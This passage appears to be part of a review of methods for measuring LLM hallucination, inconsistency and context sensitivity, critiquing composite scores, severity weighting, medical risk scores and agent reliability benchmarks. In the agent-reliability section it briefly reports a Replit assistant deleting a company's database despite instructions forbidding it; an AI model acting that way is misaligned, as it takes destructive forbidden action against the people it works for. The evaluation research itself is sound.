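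### Counting one fault twice

Equal weights can also count the same weakness more than once. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. One guesses on those questions, so its answers also change between runs and when neutral sentences are added, and it scores 20% on all three faults. The other always repeats the same wrong answers, so it scores 20% on hallucination and 0% on the other two. The average is 20% for the first model and 6.7% for the second, although both get the same number of questions wrong.

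The extra penalty is fair only if changing answers cause harm of their own. They might, for example if two patients with the same condition get different advice. But changing answers can also alert a user not to trust the model, in which case the composite ranks models in the wrong order. It is still uncertain how often the three faults occur together, so nobody knows how much double counting a typical composite contains. Ganesh and colleagues avoid the problem by sorting each question into exactly one class, so that it receives only one penalty.

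Some composite scores combine measures that overlap. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) proposes comparing models with HalluScore, which combines factual accuracy, coherence and the rate of fabrication. An invented fact is also inaccurate, so it can lower the score twice. On held-out validation data, the score's correlation was only 0.103, which corresponds to about 1% of the variance.

HalluScore does avoid a different problem with ordinary averages, which let good results make up for a terrible one. It uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the parts together and then takes a root. A model that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.63, which ranks it above a model that scores 0.6 on every part. Its geometric mean is only 0.43, so HalluScore ranks it below that model.

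An even stricter method is to cap the score after a severe error. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), which tests models that play patients in mental health interviews, caps the part of the score for the patient's history at 2 out of 5 if the model makes a single severe error there, however many other turns are error-free. A cap suits faults that good performance elsewhere can't make up for, but someone still has to decide which errors are severe.

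### The Composite Reliability Score

The Composite Reliability Score (CRS) is a good test of these ideas because its published tables let readers check the calculation. In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026) applied it to ten open models on five sets of questions. They argue that separate measures can lead to conflicting conclusions and that one score resolves the conflict. They acknowledge that they did not measure hallucination directly.

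The calibration part compares a model's expected calibration error, ECE, with the largest error among the tested models:

C = max(0, 1 − ECE / ECE_max).

The robustness part is the share of accuracy that a model keeps when the researchers add typing errors, paraphrase the question by translating it into German and back, or replace important words with misleading synonyms:

R = 1 − (average drop in accuracy / average accuracy on the original questions).

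The uncertainty part rescales AUROC so that guessing scores 0 and perfect separation of right and wrong answers scores 1:

U = (AUROC − 0.5) / 0.5.

The composite is αC + βR + γU, with each part weighted one third in the main results. Salla and colleagues describe models that score at least 0.8 as suitable for deployment with minimal supervision, and those below 0.6 as unsuitable for safety-critical settings.

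Only R is close to one of the three faults, inconsistency between wordings, but it relies on average accuracy, which can hide changes in individual answers. C and U, which carry two thirds of the weight, both concern how well a model's confidence predicts its errors. No part of the score tests the effect of neutral context.

The next table compares the published scores with two recalculations. The first averages the three parts as published. The second applies the stated formulas to the published calibration errors and AUROCs, but keeps the published R because the paper does not list each model's accuracy.

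| Model | Printed C, R, U | Published score | Average of printed parts | Score from the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8x22B | 0.91, 0.78, 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84, 0.74, 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87, 0.76, 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.81, 0.70, 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 0.81, 0.69, 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
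| Gemma 2 | 0.71, 0.68, 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.68, 0.66, 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52, 0.65, 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-3-7B | 0.16, 0.54, 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.00, 0.51, 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The published scores of the top seven models match the averages of their component scores, but those of the bottom three are too high. Falcon-7B's published score is 0.52, but its components average 0.31. Mistral-7B's components average 0.58, which would move it below the 0.6 threshold.

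Several of the parts don't follow from the formulas either. Mistral-8x22B has a calibration error of 0.031 and the largest error is 0.062, so its C should be 0.50, but the table lists 0.91. The other printed values of C, except Falcon-7B's zero, are also about 1.8 to 2 times too high. Salla and colleagues mention using predictions recalibrated after training, but the recalibrated errors would raise Mistral-8x22B's C to 0.60 at most. The values of U are also inconsistent, since Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 2 have the same AUROC, 0.852, but U is 0.64 for one and 0.71 for the other.

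R is harder to check. A value of 0.78 means Mistral-8x22B lost 22% of its accuracy, but the text gives the loss as 6–7 percent. If that figure is a share of the original accuracy, R should be about 0.93. If it is in percentage points, the model answered no more than about 32% of the original questions correctly.

These checks can't show which figures are wrong, and an unreported step might explain some of the differences. Only neighbouring models swap places in the ranking, but the deployment advice changes much more. With the formulas as stated, no model reaches 0.8, and five fall below 0.6 instead of two.

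Salla and colleagues also tried two other sets of weights and found that the order of the top three and bottom three models stayed the same. This is weak evidence that weights don't matter, because Mistral-8x22B leads on all three printed component scores and the bottom three models are in the same order on each, so any positive weights would keep those four models in place. Across all ten models, the printed component scores correlate with one another at 0.90 to 0.97. CRS has therefore hardly been tested on the problem it is meant to solve, which is choosing between models with different strengths. However, the weights that favour robustness lower Mistral-8x22B's score to 0.79, just below the threshold for minimal supervision.

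### Why the worst model matters

C depends on the largest calibration error in the test, so adding one model can change every other model's score. For example, if the largest error in a test that includes Models L and M is 0.06, adding a model with an error of 0.12 doubles the largest error used to calculate C.

| Model | Calibration error | R | U | CRS before | CRS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
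| L | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.683 |
| M | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.594 | 0.706 |

Both scores rise, M overtakes L, and M crosses the 0.6 threshold between unsuitable models and those that need human oversight, even though neither model's answers have changed. The ranking reverses because the larger maximum halves the difference between the models' values of C but leaves the differences in R and U the same.

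Scaling also affects how much each part influences the score. In the published table, C ranges from 0 to 0.91 but R only from 0.51 to 0.78, so equal weights let calibration affect the ranking far more than robustness does.

An evaluator could avoid the dependence on other models by fixing the maximum in advance. Setting it to 1, the largest possible calibration error, would put C between 0.94 and 0.97 for all ten models, so C would hardly affect the ranking. A better choice is the largest error acceptable for the intended use, though the evaluator would have to judge what that is.

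### Weighting errors by severity

None of these scores accounts for how much harm a wrong answer does. The simplest way to include severity is to give each question a weight:

severity-weighted error rate = Σ sᵢeᵢ / Σ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the severity of question i and eᵢ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose a test has ten questions with a severity of 5 and 90 with a severity of 1, and a model gets ten questions wrong. The ordinary error rate is 10%. The weighted rate is 36% if all ten errors are on the severe questions, 7% if none are, and still 10% if one is.

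The difference between the severity-weighted and unweighted error rates equals the covariance of severity and error divided by the average severity. Weighting therefore changes the result only if errors are more or less common on severe questions than on the rest. In a test on construction regulations, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gave life-safety questions a weight of 3, compliance questions 2 and general questions 1. The weights changed the error rate by about 4%, although they could have changed it by about 17%. In 87 of the 95 test runs with complete records, the difference was within the margin of error. The weighted and unweighted scores would probably have led someone to choose the same system.

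In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to models that answer questions about images. Their benchmark, UniHall, has 2,170 pairs of images and questions, each with a risk level from 1 to 5 (a question about the colour of a car is level 1). They report that weighting by risk brings automatic scores closer to human judgments.

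The evidence for combining the results into one score is weak. With weighting, the correlation with human judgments rose from 0.574 to 0.602 for the best of the four measures, but it stayed the same or fell for two of the others. It also rose for random scores, from −0.014 to 0.100. Random scores contain no information about hallucination, so at least some of the improvement may come from the weighting itself.

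A more basic limitation of fixing severity for each question is that the harm also depends on the answer. A model that misstates a drug dose by 5% would get the same penalty as one that misstates it tenfold. The scale is also arbitrary, since an error at level 5 counts five times as much as one at level 1, even if the first could kill someone and the second is trivial. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (Kim, Chng and colleagues, 2026) defines a risk-weighted hallucination rate for images of battlefield medicine, but its weights depend on the type of treatment shown, so different mistakes about the same type of treatment still count equally.

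"Severity" doesn't always refer to harm, either. In *Tone Matters* (2026), which also concerns questions about images, a judge model rates severity from 1 to 5 by how confident and specific an invented description is. A detailed description of an imaginary vase would score higher than a vague remark about an imaginary tumour. Severity scores of this kind can't be used to estimate risk.

### Risk scores for medical advice

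Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, takes a different approach and looks for language that could be dangerous if a patient acted on it. The risk-sensitive hallucination score (RSHS) searches a response for phrases in six categories: instructions about treatment, warnings against a drug or action, doses, advice on how urgently to seek care, high-risk drugs, and overconfident claims. The formula is

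RSHS(x) = Σ wₚ n(p, x) / (1 + log(1 + |x|)).

The term n(p, x) is 1 if phrase p appears in response x and 0 otherwise. The weight wₚ, which Doshi set by hand, is larger for more dangerous phrases, and |x| is the length of the response in tokens. With natural logarithms, a response whose phrases have a total weight of 5 scores 1.24 if it is 20 tokens long and 0.79 if it is 200. Adding 180 tokens of harmless text thus lowers the score by about a third, even though the dangerous instruction is still there.

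Doshi acknowledges that the score neither detects hallucinations nor assesses whether advice is correct. Searching for phrases also can't reliably distinguish "stop taking your insulin" from "never stop taking your insulin". In a test with 200 invented patient questions, the largest of three FLAN-T5 models, all small by current standards, used urgent language in 33.5% of responses, compared with 0.5% for the smallest. Some of the questions described symptoms such as chest tightness and shortness of breath, so the larger model's higher score may partly reflect better advice.

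In the follow-up, *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), Doshi replaced the phrase weights with three judge models, which rated the severity of each category from 0 to 5 according to the harm that could follow if the patient acted on the response. A response's overall risk is its highest rating in any category. Six small open models, three of them adapted for medicine, answered real patient questions. For 50 of these questions, physicians had listed claims that a good answer must contain.

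Across the 300 responses to those 50 questions, the rank correlation between the risk score and the hallucination rate was −0.065, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.18 to 0.05. Doshi concludes that factual accuracy and potential for harm are independent. If so, readers could not tell from a low hallucination rate how dangerous a model's advice is, which would be a strong reason to report both measures.

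The hallucination rate in this experiment is the share of the physicians' required claims that the response does not support, which is closer to a measure of omission. A response that contains one of four required claims and nothing false has a hallucination rate of 75%, while one that contains all four and adds an invented lethal dose has a rate of 0%.

The risk score doesn't measure hallucination either, because correct advice can raise it. One patient asked whether a migraine can last for days. Phi-3.5-mini warned that a migraine lasting more than 72 hours is a medical emergency, which Doshi describes as correct. The judges gave this warning an average severity of 3.7 out of 5, although under their instructions appropriate advice to seek care should score only 2. OpenBioLLM left out the warning and received a 0 for urgency.

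The near-zero correlation could therefore come from two effects that cancel out. Thorough answers support more of the required claims and are also likely to contain more advice about drugs and emergencies, which would produce a negative correlation. Poor answers may omit required claims and make overconfident ones, which would produce a positive correlation. Doshi's data do not show whether this happened.

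Measurement error also pulls correlations toward zero. The judges' agreement on overall risk was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If half of the variance in each measure were noise, the correlation without noise would be about −0.13, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.10. The 300 responses also answer only 50 questions, so they provide less evidence than 300 unrelated responses would. The result shows that these two scores are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show that hallucination and harm are independent. To test that, clinicians would have to identify the false statements in each response and rate the harm each statement could do.

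The follow-up provides better evidence for reporting a profile, because two models with nearly the same average risk score differed in individual categories. Mistral-7B averaged 1.43 and BioMistral, a medical version of it, averaged 1.41. But BioMistral scored about 0.15 lower on both urgency and high-risk drugs, and about 0.20 higher on overconfident claims. The increase in overconfidence is tentative, because the judges agreed poorly about that category and one of the three saw no increase.

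Calling such a total a "risk" may also mislead readers, because the total doesn't estimate how likely harm is. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which describes how to record how reliable users think a model's output is, avoids the name "hallucination risk" for this reason.

### When doing nothing is the severe error

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses physicians' judgements to score the actions that a model recommends. The benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 real requests for specialist advice and 1,000 altered versions of them. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting an antibiotic, on whether the benefit outweighs the harm and how severe an error would be. A model makes an error if it recommends an inappropriate action or omits an appropriate one. It therefore scores better if it gives a correct emergency warning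 than if it leaves the warning out.

Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A hallucination rate would miss most of these, however carefully it was weighted, because it counts only what a model states. A model that never recommended anything would have a hallucination rate of zero, but it would have made a severe error in 37% of cases.

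NOHARM also has a composite, an F1 score that penalises severe errors more than mild ones. The weights are still a matter of judgment, and the ratings describe potential rather than actual harm to patients. But Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues also publish the rate of severe errors and separate results for inappropriate and omitted actions, so readers can use the benchmark without accepting the weights. Every model did worse when the researchers changed case details that should not have affected the advice. This result combines severity with something close to inconsistency or context sensitivity, although a fall in the average score does not show how often individual recommendations changed.

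### A score for one decision

A combined score is easiest to defend when it estimates the harm from errors in one particular use. An organisation could sort each answer into exactly one outcome and give each outcome a penalty, for example 0 for a right answer, 1 for an abstention, 5 for a slightly harmful error and 100 for a severely harmful one.

| Model | Severe errors | Minor errors | Abstentions | Average cost per answer |
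|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1% | 9% | 10% | 1.55 |
| Q | 0.2% | 15% | 30% | 1.25 |

Q is the better choice despite giving more wrong answers and abstaining more often. If a severe error carried a penalty of only 20, the averages would be 0.75 for P and 1.09 for Q, and P would be better.

*Defining and Evaluating Decision and Composite Risk in Language Models* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) uses a simple version of this idea. Its "composite risk" assigns a penalty of 1 to each wrong answer and each right answer the system needlessly withholds. Despite the similar name, it does not combine different faults as CRS is meant to.

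If the test includes the wordings and contexts that real users are likely to provide, the average harm already includes the wrong answers caused by inconsistency and context sensitivity. Giving these two their own weights would count those errors twice. The organisation would score variation separately only where the variation itself does harm.

The resulting score applies only to that organisation, because it depends on how bad each outcome is for it. A hospital and a trivia website would rightly rank the same models differently, so an evaluator who serves both should publish the rate of each outcome and let them weight the outcomes themselves.

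## How do these frameworks compare with broader evaluations?

Prompt multiplicity, C3 and similar frameworks test one or two of the three faults by asking a model questions. Other evaluations cover more kinds of failure, and some test a whole application along with the people who use it. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts hallucinations by cause. *Assessing Hidden Risks of LLMs* (Ye, Ou and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to test several faults together, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests several together in agents. Two large benchmarks, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) and *TrustLLM* (2024), cover trustworthiness in general, from accuracy to fairness. The US standards agency NIST has developed the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which scores applications.

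| Scheme | What it measures | What gets a score | Correct answers needed? | Results combined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt multiplicity | Correctness and stability across prompts | Question, then benchmark | Yes, to tell right from wrong | No, three classes |
| C3 | Stability under neutral context | Question, then model | No | One score for one property |
| Prompt Sensitivity and Model Variability | Changes in hallucination rate across prompts and models | Model, or set of models | Yes | Two scores, four categories |
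| Composite Reliability Score | Calibration, robustness, uncertainty | Model | Yes | Yes, weighted average |
| PRISM | Four causes of failure | Model | Yes, or a judge model | Four rates and their average |
| Ye and colleagues | Damaged text, reworded prompts, memorised datasets | Model, or dataset | Only for error rates | No |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Consistency, robustness, predictability, safety | Agent | For most measures | Yes, except safety |
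| HELM | Seven measures, including accuracy and robustness | Model | For most measures | No, one ranking per measure |
| TrustLLM | Six dimensions, including truthfulness and robustness | Model | For most measures | No |
| CoRIx | How well an application works for its users | Application | People judge the output | Yes, in a tree that keeps the parts visible |

None of these schemes reports hallucination, inconsistency and context sensitivity as three separate results. They also define "robustness" differently. In the Composite Reliability Score, it means staying accurate when someone rewords or misspells a question. Rabanser and colleagues include coping with tool failures, and NIST includes meeting the expectations of different users. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so robustness scores from different schemes aren't comparable.

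### Hallucination split by cause

PRISM contains 9,448 test items in 65 tasks, and each item is meant to expose one of four failures. The model may have learned something wrong or outdated (a knowledge error) or never learned the answer (missing knowledge). It may also have the necessary facts but combine them badly (a reasoning error), or produce output that breaks an explicit constraint such as a word limit (an instruction-following error).

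Wu, Wang and colleagues tested 24 models. They scored closed questions against answer keys and open questions with a judge model that gave 0 to 5 points. The "hallucination rate" for each type of failure is the percentage of points the tested model lost, and the H-Score is the average of the four rates. The right-hand column below shows the H-Score recalculated from only the two knowledge rates.

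| Model | Knowledge error | Knowledge missing | Reasoning | Instructions | H-Score | Knowledge rates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8% | 6.4% | 19.7% | 15.8% | 13.9% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3% | 12.8% | 17.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.5% | 8.1% | 21.6% | 16.0% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 5.6% | 24.7% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.5% | 14.0% | 54.5% | 23.4% | 29.4% | 19.8% |

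Gemini 3 Pro has the second-best H-Score of the 24 models, but on the knowledge rates alone it would be 14th. The H-Score also counts reasoning and instruction failures, many of which aren't hallucinations in the usual sense. For example, 616 items test whether the model keeps to a length limit, and a 120-word answer to a request for 100 words breaks the instruction even if everything in it is true. An open answer that earns 4 points out of 5 also adds to the "hallucination rate", whatever the reason for the lost point. The separate rates are therefore more useful to someone who mainly wants to avoid false statements.

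PRISM assigns a cause to each error based on which item the model fails, without examining the model itself. For example, 471 of its 1,933 knowledge-error items come from TruthfulQA. A model that answers one of these 471 wrongly may have learned a myth, or it may have learned nothing about the subject and be guessing. PRISM records a knowledge error in both cases. Repeating the question in different wordings would help distinguish them, but none of the four rates measures whether repeated answers agree.

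PRISM also merges context sensitivity with hallucination. In the knowledge errors that Wu, Wang and colleagues examined most closely, the model ignored evidence in the prompt that contradicted what it had learned. Where knowledge was missing, misleading text in the prompt led the model to a wrong answer. The model relied on the prompt too little in the first case and too much in the second, but PRISM counts these failures as faulty knowledge and missing knowledge.

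PRISM adds a direct comparison of different kinds of failure in the same models, showing differences that a single overall rate would hide. The rank correlation between the knowledge-error and reasoning rates was 0.68, so models that did well on one usually did well on the other. The correlation between knowledge errors and instruction following was only 0.26, which could easily be chance with 24 models.

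### Does fixing one cause worsen another?

Wu, Wang and colleagues also report trade-offs between the four failures. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Meta's instruction-trained version, and a version with extra training on worked solutions to maths problems.

| Failure | Base model | Instruction-trained | Maths-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error | 43.2% | 38.6% | 67.0% |
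| Knowledge missing | 12.0% | 11.8% | 29.6% |
| Instructions | 35.3% | 33.8% | 61.9% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 95.0% | 95.2% | 89.1% |

The maths training reduced errors on maths by 6 percentage points and increased all the other error rates by 18 to 27 points. This is a large side effect, but it comes from one small model and one narrow set of training examples. Such training can damage a model in ways unrelated to reasoning, such as by teaching it to answer every question in the style of a maths solution. Across the 24 models, the rankings on all four failures correlate positively, whereas a general trade-off would produce negative correlations.

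The evidence that instruction training harms reasoning is much weaker. PRISM has 559 maths problems, and the published percentages match that number exactly, so the increase from 95.0% to 95.2% represents a single problem. By the same calculation, maths training raised the number of correct solutions from 28 to 61. Changing the number of worked examples in the prompt changed each rate by at most 1.3 points.

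### An early test of robustness, consistency and credibility

Ye and colleagues converted 39,253 questions from 12 datasets to multiple choice and tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT on them, and ran smaller tests on the open models LLaMA and OPT. To measure robustness, they added typos, removed or replaced words, and swapped characters for lookalikes. They recorded how many answers were wrong and how many changed.

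Ye and colleagues found that inserting stray characters into questions raised ChatGPT's error rate only from 40.2% to 41.6%, but 27.5% of its answers changed. Ganesh and colleagues later called this pattern prompt multiplicity. Ye and colleagues don't report how often answers change when the original question is asked twice, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

Deleting words raised the error rate much further, to 61.9%. Some of those errors were unavoidable, because a deleted word may carry information needed to answer the question. In an example from Ye and colleagues, deletion reduces the text "George Washington died in 1799. CDs weren't invented until 1982" to the single word "invented". Their robustness score therefore mixes unwanted sensitivity with reasonable responses to missing information.

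They tested consistency separately, by changing the instructions and shuffling the options. ChatGPT's accuracy varied by 3.2% on average, which doesn't show how many individual answers changed.

In this study, "credibility" is a property of a dataset, not of an answer. Ye and colleagues wanted to know whether a model had memorised a dataset during training, which would make the dataset useless as a test. They damaged an increasing share of the words, in steps of 10 percentage points, until the model's answer changed. If a model keeps its answer when most of the words are damaged, they infer that it has probably seen the question before.

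That inference fails for OPT on one set of common-sense questions. OPT got every answer wrong, and deleting words changed none of its answers. This stability would give it a high memorisation score, although it clearly hadn't memorised the answers. Ye and colleagues captured inconsistency and part of context sensitivity, but they had no separate measure of hallucination because they counted any wrong option as an error.

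### Twelve measures for agents

An agent can delete files or spend money as well as state falsehoods. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a company's database despite instructions forbidding it. They took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and defined 12 measures for them:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same.
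- Robustness covers what happens when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are.

They tested 15 models on 165 general research tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The original τ-bench set had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at 0 where the provider allowed it.

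If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)².

C is 1 when an agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The formula is closely related to self-consistency. The chance that two runs have the same grade is p² + (1 − p)², and C is twice that chance minus 1, so an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.

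The formula uses only grades, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers counts as perfectly consistent. It also overstates consistency when there are few runs. If an agent's true chance of success is 50%, C should be 0, but C calculated from five runs averages 0.2 because the measured success rate differs from 50% by chance. Scores from five runs and from 50 therefore aren't directly comparable.

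Robustness to rewording is accuracy with reworded instructions divided by original accuracy, capped at 1, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out here too.

Hallucination has no dimension of its own. On GAIA, it comes under safety, where a judge model, GPT-4o, checks whether the agent has broken a rule against stating false information as fact or inventing information that its sources don't support. The overall reliability score leaves out safety and averages only consistency, robustness and predictability, so an agent's false statements can lower it only through wrong final answers.

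Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from the average for a good reason. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would otherwise look excellent. But their safety score is an average too:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations).

An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity, 1, on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, which is better than the 0.95 for an agent that commits violations of severity 0.5 on 10% of tasks. Readers can't easily see the catastrophic failures unless they also get the number of violations at each severity level. The levels themselves also need checking, because the judge's instructions describe exposure of personal data as "high" severity, but the conversion to weights treats most such scores as medium, with a weight of 0.5.

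### Does reliability follow capability?

Over the 24 months of model releases in the study, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the most capable, but they are recent enough for the result to be relevant.

Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates, especially in Claude models, and they broke fewer rules. But on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed. Most agents coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but rewording the instructions still caused large drops in performance for some. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

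Part of the gap between capability and reliability may come from the definition of consistency. Suppose an older agent fails every task in all five runs, and a newer one succeeds in four of five runs on every task. Accuracy rises from 0% to 80%, while outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but they observe that some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they kept failing. The same effect could make weak models look reliable and hide improvements in stronger ones.

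This can't explain everything, because prompt robustness and predictability use other formulas. An agent that completes a refund in only three runs out of five is also a problem for customers. It would be clearer to publish the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five runs next to the share that it completes at least once. For the newer agent in the example, these are 0% and 100%, which shows that it is capable but unreliable.

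Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy must be consistent, but current models are far from that accuracy. Two agents with 60% accuracy can still differ greatly, because one may fail on the same tasks every time while the other fails unpredictably. A company can avoid giving the predictable agent the tasks it fails.

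Differences between particular models should be treated with caution. For an agent that completes 60% of 26 tasks, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points with one run per task, and repeating the runs removes only part of it. The choice of tasks also affected the results. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty τ-bench tasks, calibration improved noticeably, because agents were no longer penalized for being confident in correct answers that the answer key marked wrong.

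### Trustworthiness in general

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University published HELM in 2022, with results for 30 models on accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. HELM has no general score for hallucination, so most false answers lower accuracy just as other mistakes do. To measure robustness, the researchers altered questions with typing errors, changes of capitalisation and similar edits, then took the worst result for each question. This is stricter than comparing average accuracies, because an answer that becomes wrong under one edit can't be offset by another that becomes right. The robustness score captures inconsistency only when an edit changes the answer's grade.

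HELM Capabilities (2025), a later Stanford leaderboard, averages the scores on five tests of ability, including knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and has no separate measure of robustness. It also dropped HELM's "mean win rate", the share of other models that a model beats. A model's win rate could change whenever someone added another model to the leaderboard, and the Composite Reliability Score has a similar weakness.

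TrustLLM tested 16 models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Truthfulness includes hallucination and sycophancy, which is a form of context sensitivity when the user offers no evidence. Robustness includes handling noisy or unfamiliar inputs. Parts of context sensitivity therefore fall under both dimensions, while inconsistency has no dimension of its own. The successor, TrustGen (2025), generates new test items to keep them out of training data and adds tests for models that work with images.

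Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023) come closest to grouping the faults together in *Trustworthy LLMs*, a survey that divides trustworthiness into seven categories. They list hallucination and inconsistency separately under reliability, next to misinformation, miscalibration and sycophancy. However, they ran tests for only eight of their 29 subcategories, including hallucination but not inconsistency.

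The breadth of these schemes helps anyone who also has to consider privacy or discrimination. It is a disadvantage for measuring the three faults, because each fault gets only a few tests and the results appear under headings that mean different things in different benchmarks.

### Testing an application with its users

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tests applications, which may combine a model with instructions, a search program and an interface. The programme's web page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, lists three levels of testing: model testing, red-teaming (in which people try to provoke failures) and field testing. According to the *ARIA Design Document*, the programme simulates the conditions of real use, annotates the output to see whether a risk materialised, and then calculates CoRIx.

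*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications in the pilot. The news site ComplexDiscovery described one planned scenario, Pathfinder, as a test of factual travel recommendations. An invented landmark would be a hallucination in that test, and its consequences would depend on whether a traveller relied on it.

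The index's name can mislead because NIST defines contextual robustness broadly, as the ability to keep working in a variety of real-world contexts and to meet users' related expectations. Context here includes the users, their goals and their surroundings as well as the text around a question. An application could ignore every irrelevant sentence, as C3 requires, and still do badly because its answers don't suit the people using it. NIST also uses "confabulation" for any confidently stated falsehood, including the persistent errors that Farquhar and colleagues exclude from the term.

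CoRIx is built on measurement trees, which *Branching Out* (2025) defines and applies to a mix of user feedback, expert annotation and benchmark results. Each point in a tree summarises the points below it. Suppose a travel application has an error score of 8 out of 10 from annotators, where 10 is worst, and a dissatisfaction score of 2 from users. A simple average at the top would be 5, but the branches would show that users liked an application that often misinformed them. The tree keeps these separate scores, although the top number still depends on the chosen weights.

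CoRIx can capture hallucination and some of the effects of context sensitivity, but it combines them with other ways an application can disappoint its users. Its main addition is evidence about what happens when people act on the answers. Seven applications are too few to establish how well the index works, and NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that ARIA is not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that describes the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

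### Defences that lower one risk and raise another

Developers usually check whether a defence, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or to forget private data, works on the problem it targets. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) checked what else defences change. They compared 32 defended models with the same models before the defence was added, using nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy. They had made 18 of the defended models themselves, and the developers of the defences had released the other 14.

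Side effects were common. Of 166 effects on risks that the defence didn't target, 128 (77.1%) were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold. Most of the significant effects were increases in risk, some of more than 100%. These percentages are relative, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts as 100%, and a statistically significant effect can be small.

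To check whether ordinary retraining could have caused the changes, Meng and colleagues gave the original models in four selected cases a similar amount of harmless training. The risks did not rise in the same way. In five cases, they also repeated the defence while freezing the parts of the model that seemed to link the two risks. The defence still met its target, and the freezing offset between 35% and 196% of the increase in the other risk. An offset above 100% means that the other risk ended up lower than before the defence.

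Simple tests didn't always reveal the increases. Some defended models looked safe when the researchers asked directly for private information but leaked more under attacks designed to extract it. Similarly, hallucination tests that use one prompt per question don't measure how stable a model's answers are when the prompt changes.

Meng and colleagues did not measure hallucination, inconsistency or context sensitivity, so their figures don't show how often fixing one of these faults affects the others. There are examples of it happening, though. Retrieval made more answers consistently correct but some less stable, and asking models to paraphrase questions first turned many abstentions into wrong answers. These examples, along with the maths training in PRISM, are good reasons to run the same set of tests before and after any fix.

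### Which scheme suits which decision?

Prompt multiplicity is the most suitable of these schemes for comparing models because it grades correctness and stability on the same questions. Evaluators should use the same prompts for every model, count abstentions separately and add neutral sentences in a separate test, as C3 does. For agents, the separate measures from Rabanser and colleagues are more informative than their overall score, especially if false statements matter.

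PRISM's labels can show which kinds of task cause trouble, but diagnosing a particular model takes more detailed tests. If a customer-service model gives wrong refund rules, a developer could ask the question in several wordings, then again with the correct policy in the prompt. If the model gives the same wrong answer to every wording but answers correctly once it has the policy, this suggests a gap or error in its knowledge. If it is still wrong with the policy in the prompt, it is failing to use its context. Testing each of several prompts on several models, as Anh-Hoang and colleagues propose, would show whether a new prompt is likely to help.

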